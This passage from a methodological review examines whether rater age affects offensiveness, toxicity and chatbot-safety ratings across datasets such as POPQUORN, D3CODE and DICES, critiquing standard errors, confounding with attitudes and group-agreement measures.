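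| Davani and colleagues | Descriptive comparison of offensiveness ratings | No regression | No regression |
| Sap and colleagues, study of 571 posts | Regression on raters' identities and attitudes, not age | None mentioned | Yes |
| Schäfer and colleagues | Regression on distance from a language model's ratings | Yes | Yes |
| Maurer and colleagues | Regressions on ratings in four datasets | Yes | Yes |

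The table's first and fourth rows show that studies of the same subject can differ in whether they add an effect for each rater. Sap and colleagues added one because people in that study could rate different numbers of posts, while Kumar and colleagues, who also studied toxic comments, did not. In the part of Kumar and colleagues' data that Maurer and colleagues kept, each rater gave about 20 ratings. If ρ were 0.24 there too, the standard errors would grow by a factor of about 2.4 instead of 3.55. An increase of that size would matter much less with the thousands of raters in that data than with POPQUORN's 262.

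The problem persists in recent work. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) estimates each group's average rating by combining a language model's ratings with a small number of human ones. To show that groups differ, it uses chi-squared tests, which assume that every rating is independent, on 1,000 ratings from each of the two POPQUORN tasks. The tests found significant age differences in both offensiveness (p < 0.001) and politeness ratings.

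These tests may depend on very few people. When Mehrotra and colleagues drew 200 of the 1,000 politeness ratings at random, an average of 9.2 came from people aged 50 or over. That implies about 46 such ratings in the 1,000. A single POPQUORN rater normally gave more than that, so they could all have come from one person. The gender result is also a reason for doubt, because men averaged 1.77 and women 1.58 in the 1,000 offensiveness ratings (p = 0.0099), but they differed by only 0.02 points in the full dataset.

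### More raters or more ratings per rater

To measure an age effect more precisely, researchers can recruit more people or ask each person for more ratings. The table applies the inflation formula to a single age band, using the values estimated for POPQUORN's offensiveness task (ρ = 0.24, standard deviation = 1.1). The first row roughly matches the actual 60–64 band.

| Raters in the band | Ratings per rater | Total ratings | Equivalent independent ratings | Standard error of the band's average |
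|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50 | 750 | 59 | 0.14 |
| 15 | 100 | 1,500 | 61 | 0.14 |
| 30 | 50 | 1,500 | 118 | 0.10 |
| 75 | 10 | 750 | 237 | 0.07 |

Doubling the ratings per person barely reduces the variance, because one person's ratings are never worth more than 1/ρ independent ratings, which is about 4.2 here, and 50 ratings already provide about 3.9. The variance does halve if the number of people doubles. Spreading the original 750 ratings over 75 people would halve the standard error, although recruiting and briefing more people costs money.

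A study would need about 120 raters in each age band, each giving 50 ratings, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.2 points between two bands. With ten ratings per person, it would need about 150 raters in each band, which is 25% more people but 75% fewer ratings. POPQUORN's largest age band for offensiveness has about 37 raters.

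## Age and attitudes in toxicity and hate speech datasets

POPQUORN has too few raters in each age band to show whether age affects offensiveness ratings. Kumar and colleagues recruited 66 times as many people for their toxicity dataset and found that raters under 35 called comments toxic more often than older raters did. This clear age difference is not the one that Pei and Jurgens described. Kumar and colleagues also asked about beliefs and experiences, some of which predict toxicity ratings better than age does. Age could still affect ratings indirectly, since people of different ages often hold different beliefs.

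### Toxicity verdicts by age

The raters were US residents on Mechanical Turk, and a comment counted as toxic if the rater judged it at least "moderately toxic". The regression controls for gender, race, sexuality, politics, religiosity, parenthood, education, views on technology and toxic comments, and experience of online abuse. The ranges below are plus or minus two standard errors. The last column assumes, for illustration, that raters aged 35–44 call 30% of comments toxic.

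| Age band | Share of raters | Odds ratio | Range | Chance of a toxic verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 12% | 1.238 | 1.17–1.31 | 34.7% |
| 25–34 | 40% | 1.227 | 1.18–1.27 | 34.5% |
| 35–44 | 25% | 1 (reference) | – | 30.0% |
| 45–54 | 13% | 0.972 | 0.92–1.02 | 29.4% |
| 55–64 | 7% | 0.980 | 0.92–1.04 | 29.6% |
| 65 and over | 3% | 0.977 | 0.90–1.06 | 29.5% |

The odds of a toxic verdict are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If an older rater has a 30% chance of calling a comment toxic, the odds are 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. Multiplying by 1.227 gives odds of 0.53 for a rater aged 25–34, which is a chance of 0.53/1.53, or 34.5%. Out of 20 comments, the younger rater would call about seven toxic and the older rater six.

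The two youngest age bands have almost identical results, as do the four older bands. Toxic verdicts seem to become less common at around age 35 and then stay level. Only about 500 raters were 65 or over, but that is enough to make a large difference between them and raters aged 35–44 unlikely, at least among people with the same beliefs and experiences.

The regression has no rater intercepts, but its dispersion term widens the standard errors if people's numbers of toxic verdicts vary more than chance would allow. This term seems to have made much of the correction that rater intercepts would have made. If 17,280 people had each given 20 independent ratings, 30% of them toxic, the standard error of the log odds ratio between men and women would be about 0.0075. The published figure is 0.015, twice as large. Even if the standard errors were still too small by the factor of 2.4 estimated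 in the previous section, both younger bands would be more than three standard errors from the reference band. This age difference is therefore better supported than any in POPQUORN.

To explain the difference, Kumar and colleagues suggest that younger people may know the slang and style of attack on these sites better, or may be more sensitive because more of them have experienced harassment (27–30% of raters under 35, against 20–24% of older raters). Harassment can't explain much of the difference, because the regression already compares people who gave the same answer about it. Without that adjustment, the extra harassment would raise younger raters' odds by at most about 4%, compared with the 23% that remains after adjustment. But the question was yes-or-no, so two people who answered yes may have had very different experiences.

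Raters aged 65 and over judged comments toxic about as often as those aged 35–44, but partly for different reasons. Raters who found a comment at least slightly toxic also ticked the reasons why. The oldest raters were more likely than the 35–44s to see an attack on someone's identity (odds ratio 1.180) and less likely to see a threat (0.845), although the difference for threats (p = 0.015) misses the 0.01 threshold that Kumar and colleagues used. Raters aged 25–34 were more likely than the 35–44s to tick either reason (1.077 for identity attacks and 1.202 for threats).

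### Beliefs and experiences compared with age

The next table gives the widest gap between categories for several traits in the same regression. As with POPQUORN, this comparison slightly favors traits with many categories.

| Trait | Groups compared | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Who is most responsible for dealing with toxic comments | Law enforcement above the sender | 2.07 |
| Importance of religion | Very important above not important | 1.84 |
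| LGBTQ+ identity | Yes above no | 1.64 |
| Has been the target of similar comments | Yes above no | 1.48 |
| Effect of technology on people's lives | Very positive above very negative | 1.42 |
| Parenthood | Parents above non-parents | 1.33 |
| Age | 18–24 above 45–54 | 1.27 |
| How often toxic comments are a problem | Very frequently above occasionally | 1.17 |
| Political affiliation | Conservative above independent | 1.14 |

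Only some attitudes matter more than age. Religiosity matters much more, and so does a person's view of who should deal with toxic comments. But people who think toxic comments are very frequently a problem differ less from other raters than under-35s do from older raters. The gap between liberals and conservatives (odds ratio 1.02) is too small to distinguish from zero.

Sap and colleagues studied beliefs in more depth but report no age result in the main text or appendices. In their first study, 641 people rated the same 15 posts. Five posts had anti-Black content, five were in African American English, and five contained swearing that wasn't aimed at any group. The raters then answered questions that measured seven attitudes: racist beliefs, support for free speech even when it offends, belief that hate speech does harm, traditionalism, attachment to "correct" English, empathy and altruism.

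Raters' beliefs often correlated strongly with their ratings. For the anti-Black posts, raters' scores for racist beliefs had a correlation of −0.57 with how racist they found the posts, so the two measures shared about a third of their variation. The same ratings had a correlation of 0.53 with belief in the harm of hate speech and −0.47 with support for offensive free speech. These figures use each person's average over five posts, which removes much of the noise in single ratings, so the correlations are larger than they would be in a dataset like POPQUORN.

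The second study resembled an ordinary rating task, with 571 posts and a single question to measure each belief. Fewer links were significant, but people with more racist beliefs still rated anti-Black posts as less offensive, and traditionalists rated posts in African American English as more offensive. Neither the raters' race nor their gender was significantly linked to ratings of any type of post.

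Traditionalism is the attitude in these studies most obviously connected to age. Its scale partly measures how important raters think it is to respect parents and elders. More traditionalist raters found the swearing more offensive (a correlation of 0.25) and the anti-Black posts less offensive (−0.21). Sap and colleagues note that views of vulgarity might vary between generations, but they have no age result to show whether their own raters differed in this way.

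Suppose that the correlation between age and traditionalism were 0.3, and that age affected ratings only through traditionalism. The correlation between age and offensiveness would then be 0.3 × 0.25, or about 0.08, for the swearing, and about −0.06 for the anti-Black posts. With 641 raters, a correlation has to reach about 0.08 to be significant. Such an age effect would be hard to detect for either type of post, and would largely cancel out in a dataset with equal numbers of both.

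### Age, country and moral values in D3CODE

D3CODE's raters come from many countries and also answered a questionnaire about their moral values. Davani and colleagues compared how often raters in three age bands chose "I do not understand this message" instead of a rating. Raters aged 50 or over chose it for 5% of comments, compared with 4% in both younger bands, a statistically significant difference.

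Part of that one-point gap comes from where the older raters live. People in North America, Oceania and Western Europe chose this answer for 6% of comments, against 2% in sub-Saharan Africa, which had the fewest raters aged 50 or over. If age made no difference within any region, the oldest band would still have chosen it for about 4.3% of comments and the youngest for about 3.9%. Few older raters said they didn't understand, though they may well find unfamiliar comments harder to judge, as Pei and Jurgens suspected.

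*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper on the same raters, examined whether regional differences in offensiveness ratings could be due to differences in age. Its F statistic, which measures how much the regions differ relative to what chance would produce, was 31.5 before adjustment and 26.8 after adjusting for age. Adjusting instead for gender or socio-economic status raised it slightly, to 32.2 and 32.5 respectively. Regional differences therefore remained after adjusting for age, but age accounted for some of them.

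This is indirect evidence that age is related to offensiveness ratings in D3CODE, and the regional averages hint that younger raters gave higher ratings. Ratings were highest in the Arab countries and Latin America, where over half the raters were 30 or under. They were lowest in Oceania and the Sinosphere (China and culturally related countries), where 31% and 39% of raters were that young. If younger people also gave higher ratings within regions, adjusting for age would shrink the regional gaps, as it did. That pattern would match the results of Kumar and colleagues. But the F statistic doesn't show how large the age difference is, and some of the drop reflects the overlap between age and region.

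In the same analysis, differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variation in ratings, compared with 2.9% for differences between countries and 0.7% for differences between regions. Age could contribute to the individual share, as could moral values and many other factors.

The questionnaire scores six moral values from 1 to 5. Two of them helped explain the regional differences: care (concern to protect others from physical and emotional harm) and purity (avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination). A person who scored one point above their country's average on care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive, compared with 0.05 points for purity. Both links were highly significant (p < 0.001), but even the effect of care is modest, because a full point is a large difference on a 1-to-5 scale.

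### Which traits survive the 2026 reanalysis

Maurer and colleagues applied their strict test to both datasets. They randomly split the D3CODE raters into two halves and fitted a separate model to each. Care was the only rater trait that met their criterion by itself in both halves. Age did not, although it appeared in combination with living in Egypt. Each half had over 2,000 people, so this is stronger evidence against a large overall age effect than the equivalent POPQUORN result.

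The models for Kumar and colleagues' data used three random subsets that together made up about 16% of the ratings. Two rater variables met the criterion in all three subsets: whether the rater thought the comment should be removed, and whether they thought it was fine to see. Both measure the rater's opinion of the comment rather than general attitudes like religiosity or a view of technology.

The absence of age from this list is consistent with the original odds ratios. Each subset had about 5% of the data, which would make the standard errors about 4.3 times as large as in the full dataset. The coefficient for ages 25–34 would then be about 2.5 standard errors from zero, and the one for ages 18–24 about 1.8. Each model also included 1,652 effects and used the same horseshoe prior as for POPQUORN, so an age difference of the original size would probably not have been detected. Maurer and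 colleagues acknowledge that smaller samples may have hidden some effects.

When two traits overlap, this kind of prior also tends to keep the one that predicts ratings better and shrink the other. If older and younger people differ in how much they value care, the model could attribute to care a difference that originates with age. However, attitudes did not always predict ratings better than age in the reanalysis, since political ideology had no main effect in Measuring Hate Speech either.

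### What happens to an age effect after adjusting for attitudes

It is tempting to conclude that attitudes matter and age doesn't. But when a regression includes both, the age coefficient measures only the difference between older and younger people who hold the same attitudes. If age, or growing up at a particular time, shapes those attitudes, some of its influence goes into their coefficients instead. In the simplest case, with one attitude, the parts add up:

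total age difference = age difference at equal attitudes + (age difference in the attitude × effect of the attitude on ratings)

The figures for politics published by Sap and colleagues show how much an adjustment can remove. Conservatives rated the swearing as more offensive than liberals did, with a correlation of 0.171. They were also much more traditionalist (0.531), and the correlation between traditionalism and the same ratings was 0.252. The standard formula for adjusting one correlation for another trait gives

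(0.171 − 0.531 × 0.252) / (1 − 0.531²) ≈ 0.05

With 641 raters, 0.05 is too small to distinguish from zero. A researcher who controlled for traditionalism would report no effect of politics, even though conservatives in this sample found swearing more offensive. The adjusted result shows that they did so mostly because they were more traditionalist, or because of something closely tied to traditionalism.

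The same thing could happen with age, and the case for it is simpler in one respect because attitudes can't change a person's age, whereas politics and traditionalism may influence each other. If an attitude differs between age bands, either age or cohort has shaped it, or the study recruited unrepresentative people in some bands.

The regression by Kumar and colleagues adjusts for several traits of this kind. Religious raters and parents were both more likely to rate comments as toxic, and both groups are probably larger among older raters. Suppose, for illustration, that raters aged 65 and over were 25 percentage points more likely than those aged 35–44 to call religion very important, and 25 points less likely to call it not important. Without the adjustment for religion, their odds ratio would be about 1.14 instead of 0.977, so they would appear harsher than the 35–44s instead of equally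 harsh. POPQUORN's regression doesn't adjust for religion or parenthood, which may partly explain why its oldest raters look harsher than its middle-aged ones.

Adjusting for a rater's other judgments of the same comment is even more questionable. Kumar and colleagues asked how toxic a comment was, then whether the rater would want to see it and whether it should be allowed online, all while the comment was still on the screen. The answers do differ, since raters who called a comment at least slightly toxic said they would never want to see it in only 37% of cases. But someone who reacts strongly to a comment will probably answer all three questions strongly.

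In an invented example, 100 older and 100 younger people rate one comment from 1 to 5. Everyone who wants it removed gives it 4 and everyone else gives it 2, whatever their age. If 60 of the older people and 40 of the younger ones want it removed, the older group averages 3.2 and the younger group 2.8. The age gap is 0.4 points, but adjusting for the removal verdict reduces it to zero. So the fact that the two verdicts survived the reanalysis does little to explain why people differ, because each verdict is close to being another measurement of the rating itself.

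Care is a better candidate for an explanation because it describes a person in general, and its questionnaire doesn't mention the comments. But it can't explain a large age effect in D3CODE. Even if older people scored a full point higher on care than younger people, the link of 0.14 found by Davani and colleagues would produce an age difference of only 0.14 points on the five-point offensiveness scale.

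The order of the questions also matters. Kumar and colleagues asked for views on technology and toxic comments before the rating task, so the comments could not have influenced those answers. They asked about harassment after the task, referring to comments "similar to the ones you reviewed", and note that the comments a person had just rated may have influenced the answer. If so, adjusting for that answer could remove part of a real age difference or create a false one. The moral questionnaire in D3CODE and the attitude scales in the 15-post study also came after the ratings.

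Some adjustments, such as controlling for country, are clearly worth making. In D3CODE, more than two thirds of the raters from China were aged 30–50, compared with fewer than half in every other country, and the Chinese raters gave unusually low offensiveness scores. An analysis that ignored country would therefore make raters aged 30–50 look more lenient than they are.

Researchers need the total age difference, including whatever comes from religion, traditionalism or care, to tell whether recruiting older raters would change a dataset's labels. If they already know each rater's attitudes and want to know whether age also helps predict ratings, they need the difference adjusted for those attitudes. The toxicity model of Kumar and colleagues gives only the adjusted difference.

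An analyst could estimate the total age difference from either their data or D3CODE, because both record age and attitudes for the same people. The analyst could fit one regression with age and country (or age alone for the US data), add the attitudes in a second, and see how much the age coefficients change. Both regressions would need rater intercepts. They should also use the five-point scores rather than toxic verdicts, because adding a strong predictor to a logistic regression can change the odds ratio for age even when that predictor is unrelated to age.

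## Age and safety ratings of chatbot conversations in DICES

The main analysis of DICES found that Generation Z raters called more chatbot conversations unsafe than older raters did. Kumar and colleagues found a difference in the same direction for toxic comments. The published DICES estimate looks very precise, but much of that precision may come from two people whose ages appear twice in the data.

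### How one "yes" makes a conversation unsafe

The conversations come from a collection of about 8,000 in which people tried to provoke a Google chatbot into a bad reply. Each has at most five turns. Raters read the whole conversation but judge only the chatbot's last turn, answering No, Yes or Unsure to a list of questions about possible problems. Aroyo and colleagues combine each rater's answers into one verdict, which is unsafe if any answer is Yes, unsure if there is no Yes but at least one Unsure, and safe if every answer is No. In DICES-350, just over 60% of verdicts were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

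This rule can turn a small difference in readiness to say Yes into a much larger difference in verdicts. DICES-350 has 16 questions plus an "other" option in three categories, so a rater has 19 chances to say Yes. If the answers were independent, the chance of an unsafe verdict would be

1 − (1 − p)¹⁹

where p is the chance that the rater says Yes to any one question. A rater who says Yes 2% of the time would call 32% of conversations unsafe, and one who says Yes 3% of the time would call 44% unsafe. A gap of one percentage point has become a gap of twelve. With the 24 questions in DICES-990, the same two raters would call 38% and 52% of conversations unsafe.

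Real answers are not independent, since someone who finds a reply hateful may say Yes to several questions about bias. If each rater gave the same answer to every question about a conversation, the gap would stay at one point, so the real gap is somewhere between one and twelve points. The rule enlarges the gap only in percentage points, since the stricter rater says Yes 1.5 times as often as the other but gives only about 1.4 times as many unsafe verdicts.

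A verdict of "unsafe" doesn't show what the rater objected to. A 20-year-old who objects to an insensitive joke and a 60-year-old who objects to bad medical advice would both give that verdict. TensorFlow, a software library that distributes DICES, lists the questions in each set. The subjects covered in DICES-350 include insensitive remarks, profanity, medical or financial advice, product endorsements and polarizing topics. DICES-990 has no questions about endorsements or political affiliation but has more detailed ones about violence and hatred. An analysis that pools the two sets therefore combines verdicts based on different definitions of "unsafe".

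### The raters in DICES-350

Aroyo and colleagues aimed for 120 US raters, with ten in each combination of three generations and four ethnic groups (Asian, Black, Latine and White). Balancing the groups this way keeps ethnic differences from being mistaken for age effects. They recruited 123 people, but 56 were from Gen Z instead of the planned 40, and some were multiracial.

Every rater judged all 350 conversations, so no generation saw a more offensive selection than another. At the median of two minutes per conversation, this would take almost 12 hours. The 27 oldest raters who passed the quality checks gave 9,450 ratings, but if these cluster as strongly as POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings, they provide only as much information as about 110 independent ratings.

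The quality checks removed 19 raters.

| Generation | Recruited | Removed | Share removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gen Z | 56 | 7 | 12.5% | 49 |
| Millennial | 36 | 8 | 22.2% | 28 |
| Gen X or older | 31 | 4 | 12.9% | 27 |
| All | 123 | 19 | 15.4% | 104 |

Millennials had the largest share of raters removed, but differences this large would arise by chance about 40% of the time. The checks looked for people who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) report in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* that they also flagged raters who disagreed with others unusually often, then inspected each case by hand. Such a check can remove people who sincerely hold unusual views, but it probably had little effect on the comparison between the youngest and oldest raters, because almost the same share of each group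 was removed.

The boundary between the generations is imprecise because the age ranges offered in the survey (18–24, 25–34, 35–44, 45–64 and 65 or over) do not match the usual birth years. A person aged 35–44 in 2023 was most likely a millennial but could have belonged to Gen X. "Gen X or older" therefore begins at either 35 or 45, depending on where the researchers put this range.

### Why one conversation cannot show an age effect

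Homan and colleagues open their analysis with a conversation in which the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and eight were unsure. The share who called it unsafe was 55% among Gen Z raters and 67% among those in Gen X or older, and 36% among White raters and 70% among Black raters.

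These percentages correspond to 27 of 49 Gen Z raters and 18 of 27 Gen X or older raters, leaving 16 of 28 millennials (57%). The gap between the youngest and oldest raters would have vanished if three of the oldest had answered differently. The standard error of that gap is about 11.5 percentage points, so the data are compatible with anything from an 11-point gap in the opposite direction to a 35-point gap in the same direction. The ethnic gap is 34 points, about 2.5 standard errors, so it is harder to attribute to chance. But Homan and colleagues chose this conversation as an illustration, so even the ethnic gap is weaker evidence than the same result in a randomly chosen conversation.

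Even if the generations did not differ at all, chance would produce an age gap of 12 points or more in roughly a third of the 350 conversations, and in about half of those the older raters would give more unsafe verdicts. This conversation also runs against the overall result, since older raters gave fewer unsafe verdicts across all the conversations. Older Americans may associate the word "lynching" more strongly with events they or their parents remember. That could explain the reversal, but with 27 older raters, chance is just as good an explanation.

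### How the models estimate the age effect

Homan and colleagues pooled DICES-350 with DICES-990, for a total of 252 raters, 1,340 conversations and 101,286 safety ratings. They describe seven models but list results for eight. Three use all the conversations, and the other five use only the 656 that an expert rated for harmfulness, from benign to extreme. In both groups, the simplest model has no rater traits, the next adds ethnicity, gender, age and education, and the most complex adds interactions between ethnicity and the other traits. All eight have an intercept for each rater and each conversation.

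The models are ordinal probit models. They assume that each rater's impression of how unsafe a conversation is falls on an unobserved continuous scale. The rater answers "safe" if the impression is below a first cut-off, "unsafe" if it is above a second, and "unsure" if it is in between. The models estimate the cut-offs and how far each rater trait shifts impressions along the scale. One unit on the scale is the standard deviation of the variation that remains after accounting for the rater and the conversation.

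Age enters through two terms. The names of these terms match the standard coding for three ordered groups:

| Generation | Value in the linear term | Value in the quadratic term |
|---|---|---|
| Gen Z | −0.71 | +0.41 |
| Millennial | 0 | −0.82 |
| Gen X or older | +0.71 | +0.41 |

The linear coefficient measures the trend from the youngest to the oldest generation. The quadratic coefficient measures how far millennials are from the midpoint between the other two generations. The quadratic term has the same value for Gen Z as for Gen X or older, so the gap between these two groups depends only on the linear term and equals 1.41 times the linear coefficient.

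The next table gives the main estimates with 95% credible intervals. A negative estimate means that older raters gave fewer unsafe verdicts. Homan and colleagues prefer the models with ethnicity combinations because they predict slightly better. The estimates without combinations are logarithms of the published figures.

| Conversations | Ethnicity combinations | Linear age term | Quadratic age term |
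|---|---|---|---|
| All | No | −0.41 (−0.50 to −0.31) | Not reported |
| All | Yes (preferred) | −0.43 (−0.60 to −0.26) | 0.19 (−0.15 to 0.55) |
| With harm ratings | No | −0.31 (−0.44 to −0.18) | Not reported |
| With harm ratings | Yes (preferred) | −0.60 (−0.82 to −0.37) | 0.24 (−0.12 to 0.59) |

In the model of all conversations without combinations, Gen X or older raters are 1.41 × 0.41, or about 0.57 units, below Gen Z. The standard deviation of impressions across all raters and conversations is about 1.6 units, so the gap is about 0.36 standard deviations. If the older raters called 30% of conversations unsafe, Gen Z would call about 43% unsafe. This difference is large, but the one-Yes rule may account for part of it.

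A gap of this size could affect the dataset's labels. In 30% of the DICES-350 conversations, a safety expert judged the conversation unsafe while most raters judged it safe, and the reverse happened in 4%. If older raters do give fewer unsafe verdicts, adding more of them would widen the disagreement between raters and experts.

The quadratic estimates suggest that most of the drop comes between Gen Z and millennials. In the preferred model of all conversations, the positions on the scale are +0.38 for Gen Z, −0.16 for millennials and −0.23 for Gen X or older. But the intervals for both quadratic estimates include zero, so the data are also compatible with a steady decline.

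### Which way the age effect runs

Homan and colleagues contradict themselves about the direction of the age effect. They write in their results that older generations gave fewer safe ratings, but in a figure caption and the discussion they write that younger raters were more likely to call conversations unsafe.

The coefficients support the second version. The models code safe as 0, unsure as 1 and unsafe as 2, so a positive coefficient means a shift towards unsafe. The coefficient for expert-rated harm is positive, as expected if people are more likely to call a conversation unsafe when it is more harmful. The linear age coefficient is negative, so older raters gave fewer unsafe ratings.

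The 2023 paper also claims that each step up in generation goes with 35% fewer safe ratings. The 35% figure seems to come from exponentiating the coefficient, −0.43, which gives 0.65. Exponentiating a coefficient gives an odds ratio in a logistic regression but not in a probit model. Even in a logistic regression, the negative sign would mean fewer unsafe ratings.

*Intersectionality in AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2024) is a shorter version that omits the 35% claim and the age percentages for the lynching conversation, but keeps the ethnic percentages. Its age estimates are almost identical, at −0.43 (−0.60 to −0.26) for the linear term and 0.19 (−0.16 to 0.55) for the quadratic. The contradiction about direction remains, so a reader who checks only the results section of either version will probably get the direction wrong.

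### Age combined with ethnicity and gender

In a model with interactions between age and ethnicity, the main age coefficient is the trend for the reference group, here White raters. Each interaction term is the difference between another group's trend and theirs. The estimate of −0.60 is therefore the trend among White raters, which helps explain why it is almost twice the −0.31 for all raters together.

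East Asian raters are the clearest exception. In the preferred model of conversations with harm ratings, their combination term is +0.50 (0.22 to 0.79), which leaves a trend of only −0.09. In the model of all conversations, the term is +0.23 (−0.02 to 0.49), which leaves a trend of −0.20. Homan and colleagues also describe a weaker age trend among Black raters, but the estimates from both models are too uncertain to support this. In the model of all conversations, the term for Black raters is +0.27 (−0.30 to 0.85).

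Each preferred model has 14 terms that combine age with ethnicity, a linear and a quadratic term for each of seven ethnic groups. About one in 20 of their 95% intervals would exclude zero by chance even if no group differed from White raters. In the 2023 harm model, only the interval for the East Asian linear term excludes zero. In the 2024 model of all conversations, only the interval for the quadratic term for "other" ethnicities does, and that group has seven people. The combined terms hardly improve the harm model's predictions, changing its fit score by about four points out of 26,500.

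None of the models combines age with gender or with the harm rating, so they cannot show whether the generational gap is wider among women than among men, or whether it is limited to the most harmful conversations.

### Intervals narrower than the number of raters allows

The interval for age is suspiciously narrow. In the model of all conversations without combinations, raters' personal levels have a standard deviation of about 0.90 units. The usual formula for comparing two groups of people, applied to 64 Gen Z raters and 117 Gen X or older raters, gives a standard error of about

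0.90 × √(1/64 + 1/117) ≈ 0.14

The published interval implies a standard error of only 0.07 for the same gap. The formula works well for gender, where it gives 0.11 with 134 women and 117 men, close to the 0.12 that the published interval implies.

A possible explanation is that some raters were recorded under two different ages. Homan and colleagues' generation counts add up to 254, two more than their 252 raters. The study had three phases, two for DICES-990 and one for DICES-350, and 13 people took part in both of the first two. If two people appear in the data once as Gen Z and once as Gen X or older, the model would include hundreds of ratings by the same person under each age. Any change in that person's ratings would then appear as an age effect with little uncertainty, because the person's usual rating level cancels out.

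Recording one person under both Gen Z and Gen X or older would narrow the interval for the linear term but not the quadratic term, because both age groups have the same value in the quadratic term. In the preferred model of all conversations, the linear interval is about half as wide as the quadratic interval. The linear intervals are also too narrow for the number of people among White and East Asian raters, but not among Black, Latine or South Asian raters. One such person among the White raters and one among the East Asian raters would account for this pattern, and the apparent exception for East Asian raters could then rest largely on one individual.

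The evidence for double-counted raters is circumstantial, and another mistake could have produced the same intervals. If raters were counted twice, the age estimate would be unreliable as well as its interval too narrow, because a model gives the most weight to its most precise information. By a rough calculation, the two people would supply about three quarters of the weight behind the estimate. The direction found by Homan and colleagues may still be right, but the other 250 raters might show a much larger gap, a smaller one or none. This would be easy to check, because the released data include each rater's identification number and age band with every rating.

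### Generation counts and country

The two teams also report different generation counts for DICES-990. Homan and colleagues count 64 Gen Z, 73 millennial and 117 Gen X or older raters in the pooled data. Subtracting the 104 raters in DICES-350 leaves 15, 45 and 90 for DICES-990. Aroyo and colleagues report 31, 43 and 43 for that set before quality checks, and give no age for another 56 people.

The counts could be compatible if most of those 56 were Gen X or older and about a dozen Gen Z raters worked on both sets. After quality checks, the two sets have 264 raters in total, 12 more than Homan and colleagues count, which would allow for such an overlap. TensorFlow's description of the data lists the same three age bands for both sets but gives no counts, so checking this requires the data files.

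If the subtraction is roughly right, age is confounded with dataset. About three quarters of Gen Z raters would come from DICES-350, whose raters were all in the US, and about three quarters of the oldest raters would come from DICES-990, where just over half the raters were in India. A simple comparison of generations in the pooled data would therefore also reflect differences in the raters' countries, the conversations they rated and the questions they answered.

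The models partly adjust for this with a term for the phase of data collection, which accounts for the average difference between the two sets. The term would not account for differences in how generations react to particular questions. For example, if younger raters were especially likely to object to insensitive remarks, this would show up directly in DICES-350 but would mostly be missing from DICES-990.

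The models have no separate term for country. Homan and colleagues use the "South Asian" category to represent it, and in the 2024 version they say that this category contains 92 raters from India and five from the US. However, their table of raters lists only 46 South Asian people, along with 44 who gave no ethnicity and may include some of the Indian raters. Regression software normally drops people with missing answers, so the models with rater traits probably used closer to 208 raters than 252.

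Still, country is unlikely to have created the age effect. South Asian raters gave more unsafe verdicts than White raters and are probably more common in the older generations. An incomplete adjustment for country would therefore make older raters look stricter, but they were more lenient in the models. The main age estimates in the preferred models are also less likely to reflect country differences, because they describe White raters, nearly all of whom were presumably in the US.

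A better test would use DICES-350 alone, whose raters all live in the US and judged the same conversations. Comparing its 49 Gen Z raters with its 27 Gen X or older raters would give a standard error of about 0.22 units. A true gap of 0.57 would be about 2.6 standard errors from zero, so the study would detect it roughly three times out of four, but it could miss a gap half that size.

*Whose View of Safety?* (2025) introduces DIVE, a safety dataset of 1,000 prompts for image generators, with raters recruited from combinations of demographic groups, as in DICES-350. The paper reports that groups differed significantly in how harmful they found the images, and that these differences depended on context. A generational gap in image ratings would not confirm the one in DICES, because images and chatbot replies can offend people for different reasons.

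## Agreement within and between age groups

Age groups with the same average rating can still differ in how closely their members agree. Suppose younger and older raters judge whether two comments are offensive. All the younger raters call comment A offensive and none call comment B offensive. Among the older raters, 80% call A offensive and 20% call B offensive. Both groups call comments offensive half the time, so the age coefficient is zero, but the older raters agree with each other less.

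Two younger raters always agree, a younger and an older rater agree 80% of the time, and two older raters agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). An older rater is therefore more likely to agree with a younger rater than with another older rater.

### The group association index

Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, turned comparisons of this kind into a set of measures. Their main measure of in-group agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, calculated within one group. For cross-group agreement they make the same calculation on pairs that combine one member of the group with one outsider. Both measures have the form

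agreement = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

In the example, chance alone would make two raters disagree half the time. In-group agreement is 1 for the younger raters and 1 − 0.32/0.5 = 0.36 for the older ones, and cross-group agreement is 1 − 0.20/0.5 = 0.60. The group association index is the ratio of the two:

index = in-group agreement / cross-group agreement

The index is 1.67 for the younger group and 0.60 for the older group. An index of 1 means that people agree with their own group as much as with outsiders.

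A group can have a high index without having its own point of view. In the example, the older raters lean the same way as the younger ones on both comments, only less consistently. If two groups differ only in consistency, cross-group agreement equals the square root of the product of their in-group agreements, here √(1 × 0.36) = 0.60. Cross-group agreement suggests that the groups see the comments differently only if it falls below that level.

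### Reshuffling raters

An index of 1.05 could easily arise by chance, so Prabhakaran and colleagues test each result by randomly reassigning personal details among the raters, so that a 25-year-old's ratings might count as a 60-year-old's. The researchers recalculate the measure for these artificial age groups and repeat the process many times. If the real group has a more extreme value than nearly all the artificial ones, chance is an unlikely explanation.

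The test keeps each person's ratings together, so the artificial groups have the same clustering as the real ones. This avoids the problem that made POPQUORN's standard errors too small.

The test's p-value is the share of artificial groups with values more extreme than the observed one, counted only on the side of the middle where the observed value fell. Because the data determine the side, about one group in ten would reach p < 0.05 by chance, instead of one in twenty.

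Testing many groups makes false alarms more likely. DICES-350 has ten groups by age, gender and ethnicity. With ten independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% if each test has a 5% error rate, and 65% if each has a 10% rate. Prabhakaran and colleagues therefore also report which results survive the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each its own limit. With ten tests, the limit is 0.005 for the smallest, 0.010 for the next and so on up to 0.05. The largest p-value below its limit counts as significant, as do all the smaller ones. The correction is meant to ensure that no more than about 5% of the results declared significant are false.

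### Age groups in D3CODE

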